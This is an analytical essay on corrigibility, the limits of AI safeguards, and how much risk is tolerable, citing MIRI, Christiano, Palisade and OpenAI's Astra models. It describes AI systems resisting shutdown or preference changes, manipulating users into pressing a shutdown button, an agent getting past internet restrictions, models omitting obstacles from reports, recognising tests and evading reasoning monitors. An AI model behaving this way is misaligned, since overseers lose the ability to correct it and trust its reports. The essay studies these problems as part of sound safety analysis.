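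One commenter on the post thought the workshops had looked in the wrong place by assuming agents that maximise expected value. People, animals and language models don't fit that description well, partly because calculating the best action takes energy and time. Another commenter replied that expected value theory is still the best available, and that it remains useful despite its flaws, like Newton's theory of gravity. A third answered that physicists know when Newton's theory fails, whereas nobody has a reliable rule for when an agent will behave like a maximiser. The lack of such a rule is a good reason to doubt predictions about real agents that rest on the theory alone.

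### Harm that allows no second attempt

Bounded guarantees, layers of protection and monitoring all leave some failures for people to notice and correct. MIRI's researchers argue that relying on people to correct failures won't work with an AI system much more capable than they are, because a serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

They observe that an agent usually achieves a goal better if it keeps running and keeps that goal. Solving hard problems also means finding ways around obstacles, and a capable agent may treat a safeguard as another obstacle. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural" and expect that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably break one property or both.

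Their experience with simple models supports this view. Suppose an AI has two goals, to follow instructions until someone presses a button and then to shut down cleanly. A developer scales the two goals so that the AI expects a score of 10 either way and has no reason to influence the button. Then a supplier cancels an order, and the AI expects only 6 from following its instructions. Shutdown is still worth 10, so the AI would now gain by frightening someone into pressing the button.

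Another patch makes the AI plan as if nobody will ever press the button. This can give the AI a reason to arrange for every setback to terrify its user into pressing the button. Because the AI treats a press as impossible, it concludes that the setbacks won't happen.

MIRI's researchers expect training to produce only an imitation of corrigibility that passes the developers' tests. Developers can test an AI safely only while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it can. The researchers compare this to testing whether a co-worker would make a good dictator by having him pretend to rule a town. The townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

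Paul Christiano is more hopeful about repeated correction. He argues that a nearly corrigible agent will want to help its developers make it more corrigible, because it knows that they would prefer this, so small errors would correct themselves. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this process will fix the faults that people can see and then stop making progress. It compares the problem to building a cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. Tests will reveal leaks and drag, but preparing the ship for ocean storms after ten years of wear also requires a theory of waves and corrosion. AI developers lack such a theory, and if they train away each fault they see, they may only teach the system to pass the test.

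A common reply is that every fix still improves the odds. The post's author agrees, but expects the improvement to level off quickly. Suppose a system has 100 faults and testing can reveal only 90 of them, so 10 remain however long the developers test. If each fault has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, fixing the 90 reduces the overall chance from 63% to about 10%. If each has a 20% chance, the overall chance is still 89% after the 90 are fixed. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous the faults that testing can't reveal are, and nobody has measured that.

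Another reply is that early systems will be weaker, so they will probably fail in ways that people survive and learn from. People recovered from one serious failure, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted its large paused training run on 28 August 2026, after introducing new safety and security requirements. But learning from failures can take several attempts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got past its internet restrictions, and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

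Early failures also teach people nothing about an agent that hides its intentions. The basin post points out that an AI that is better at research than people could discover that it would rather not be corrected and give no sign of it, because an agent can easily pass a corrigibility test if it knows it is being tested. Christiano's argument doesn't need the agent to be honest about everything, but developers do need to know how far they can trust its answers about itself.

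Critics have also questioned MIRI's evidence. MIRI's researchers cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, a result they say informed people had long expected. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* answers that later work found equally capable models that didn't resist, so capability alone doesn't produce the behaviour.

The same commenter discusses a test by Palisade Research, an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, in which models interfered with a shutdown script while solving maths problems. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found that the models seemed to think the user wanted them to finish the problems. When he told them that allowing the shutdown mattered more, they stopped resisting. A Palisade employee replied that some models still resisted after explicit instructions about priorities,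 and that resistance increased when Palisade moved the instructions into the part of the prompt reserved for developers. Misunderstanding explains some of the resistance, but probably not all of it.

The commenter mainly objects that MIRI counts a hard-to-steer model as confirmation but dismisses an easily fixed one as too stupid to matter. This is a fair criticism of how confident anyone should be, but it doesn't refute the argument about much more capable agents, which doesn't depend on what current models do. If an agent hid its intentions until it could defeat every protection, a bounded chance of failure would protect people only once. MIRI argues that developers should stop advancing the most capable AI, and that corrigibility might become achievable if researchers many decades from now are much better at giving AI systems goals. A designer who accepts the limits on corrigibility but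 not the case for stopping needs some other reason to think the agent can't win, such as evidence that it lacks the ability or the access.

### Usefulness given up

Even protections that work make a system less useful. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to complete a task, and a person takes five minutes to answer each question. If the agent asks before every step, it waits nearly 17 hours. If it asks only before the five steps that can't be undone, it waits 25 minutes.

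An agent with limited optimisation doesn't have to wait, but it may miss rare solutions. Suppose a chemist wants the one molecule in a million that treats a disease. A quantilizer that picks from the best-scoring 1% of the chemist's own candidates has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it, even if it scores highest. When the task is to write a routine letter, the top 1% contains thousands of equally good choices, so the limit makes almost no difference.

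False alarms cause problems mainly in long tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, a harmless 200-step task has an 87% chance of at least one interruption. At 0.01%, the chance is about 2%.

| Protection | What it mainly gives up | Where the loss is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | People's time, and speed | Tasks with many decisions that need approval |
| Limited optimisation | The best solutions | Research and design, where good answers are rare |
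| Monitoring with false alarms | Reliability, and some harmless actions | Long tasks, and legitimate work that looks unusual |

A designer can therefore choose protections to suit the task. An agent that searches for molecules could optimise without limits in a simulation and ask for approval only before anyone makes the resulting molecule, which takes one request instead of 200. An agent that answers customers' emails could optimise within limits and not ask for approval.

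OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a model becoming more useful without reliably deferring to its users. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was less inclined than before to give up when a task became hard, but it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Both behaviours could have the same source, because a model that persists past obstacles may also persist past those that someone put there on purpose. MIRI's argument predicts this pattern, but one model isn't enough to show that developers can't improve both usefulness and deference.

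Protections also use computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% compute overhead for its new safety monitoring. If this comes on top of the ordinary work, the same machines complete about 17% fewer tasks. The article treats the figure as a more honest statement of residual risk than any claim made at a launch. The overhead is some evidence that OpenAI considers the problem unsolved, but it doesn't measure how likely a failure is, because a monitor that uses a lot of computing power can still miss most of what matters.

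Designers weighing these losses also need to consider how users will respond to the protections. Users who find the interruptions intolerable may switch the protections off or move to a competitor that has none, so a weaker protection that people keep using can prevent more harm than a stronger one they avoid.

### How a tolerated failure becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, and called the process the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they investigated and judged it tolerable. After that, each safe return made the damage seem more normal. On the cold morning of the *Challenger* launch, a seal failed and all seven astronauts died.

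The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, reported that when gas ate a third of the way through a ring on an earlier flight, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design didn't allow for any erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. The shuttle's 24 earlier successful missions were also weak evidence of safety, because by the calculation for clean test runs they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

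Accepting an impossibility theorem makes this kind of drift easier, because people can use the theorem to excuse any failure. A theorem that proves some agents will sometimes fail does not prove that any particular failure was unavoidable. Suppose the travel company's agent books the wrong date for one customer in 500. If the staff blame the general limits of AI, they may never find out that the agent misreads American dates, which someone could fix in an afternoon.

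A designer can make drift harder by writing down the acceptable failure rate before testing and requiring an explanation for each serious failure, even when the total is within the limit. It also helps if someone who gains nothing from the launch has to approve any change to the limit. People can still decide to accept more risk, but they have to do so openly.

### Who decides what is tolerable

British safety law has long required employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that this allows an employer to leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to avert it are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

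Suppose each of 100 factory workers has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of a faulty valve, and a better valve would remove that risk for 20 years. On average it would prevent 0.02 deaths. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £40,000, so a valve costing £100,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test, the factory would have to buy it if the inspector considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, which here is £120,000.

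Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, adds upper limits. Its guidance suggests that a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below about 1 in a million, it usually asks for no further reduction. A 1% chance that an AI system would kill everyone within a year would be a hundred times the limit for the public. Disagreements about building such a system are mostly about whether the chance is anywhere near 1%, which no test or record of past accidents can settle.

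Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Then they must control the risks they can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. They must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance, which guards against drift.

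"Technically feasible" sounds stricter than "reasonably practicable" because it doesn't mention cost. But Article 9 lets the provider judge what is acceptable, and for many high-risk systems the provider also carries out the assessment that the law requires before sale. Under the British test, the employer also decides first, but after an accident it has to prove to a court that it could not reasonably have done more. Neither rule gives the people who bear the risk a say in the decision. Article 9 also doesn't cover general-purpose models themselves, for which the Act has separate rules, so the companies that build the most capable systems still make much of the decision about them.

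### Company decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing potentially dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for Anthropic's change is that if one careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. The case against it is that companies are most tempted to skip safeguards in a close race, so the promise lapses when people need it most. The Health and Safety Executive doesn't let an employer argue that it can't afford a precaution, but it can enforce the same rule on the employer's competitors. No regulator does this for every developer of frontier AI. The change therefore weakens Anthropic's commitment, even if the reason for it is real.

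On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company gave up a launch planned for October, and its decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release.

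Jain also said that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, a remark that Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes from CNBC. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any customer had used the models involved, so a company also needs a standard for what it runs internally.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes these findings from OpenAI's system card (a safety report published with a model) and credits the company with reporting them plainly.

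thezvi also argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of the tests that it doesn't recognise, behaves perfectly in the rest, and recognises 20% of them. Its measured rate is 1.6%. If its successor misbehaves twice as often but recognises 60% of the tests, its measured rate is also 1.6%. Whether this has happened with Astra is unknown, but an unchanged score can't rule it out.

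OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its work to users, and GPT-6.2 also had a reporting problem. The problem in GPT-6.2 may be much milder, and OpenAI released the model with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. But Jain's description of the release standard doesn't include a number, so outsiders can't tell from it whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or a lower one. OpenAI could let outsiders check by publishing, before it tests its next model, the highest rates of unauthorised actions and misleading reports it would accept for release.
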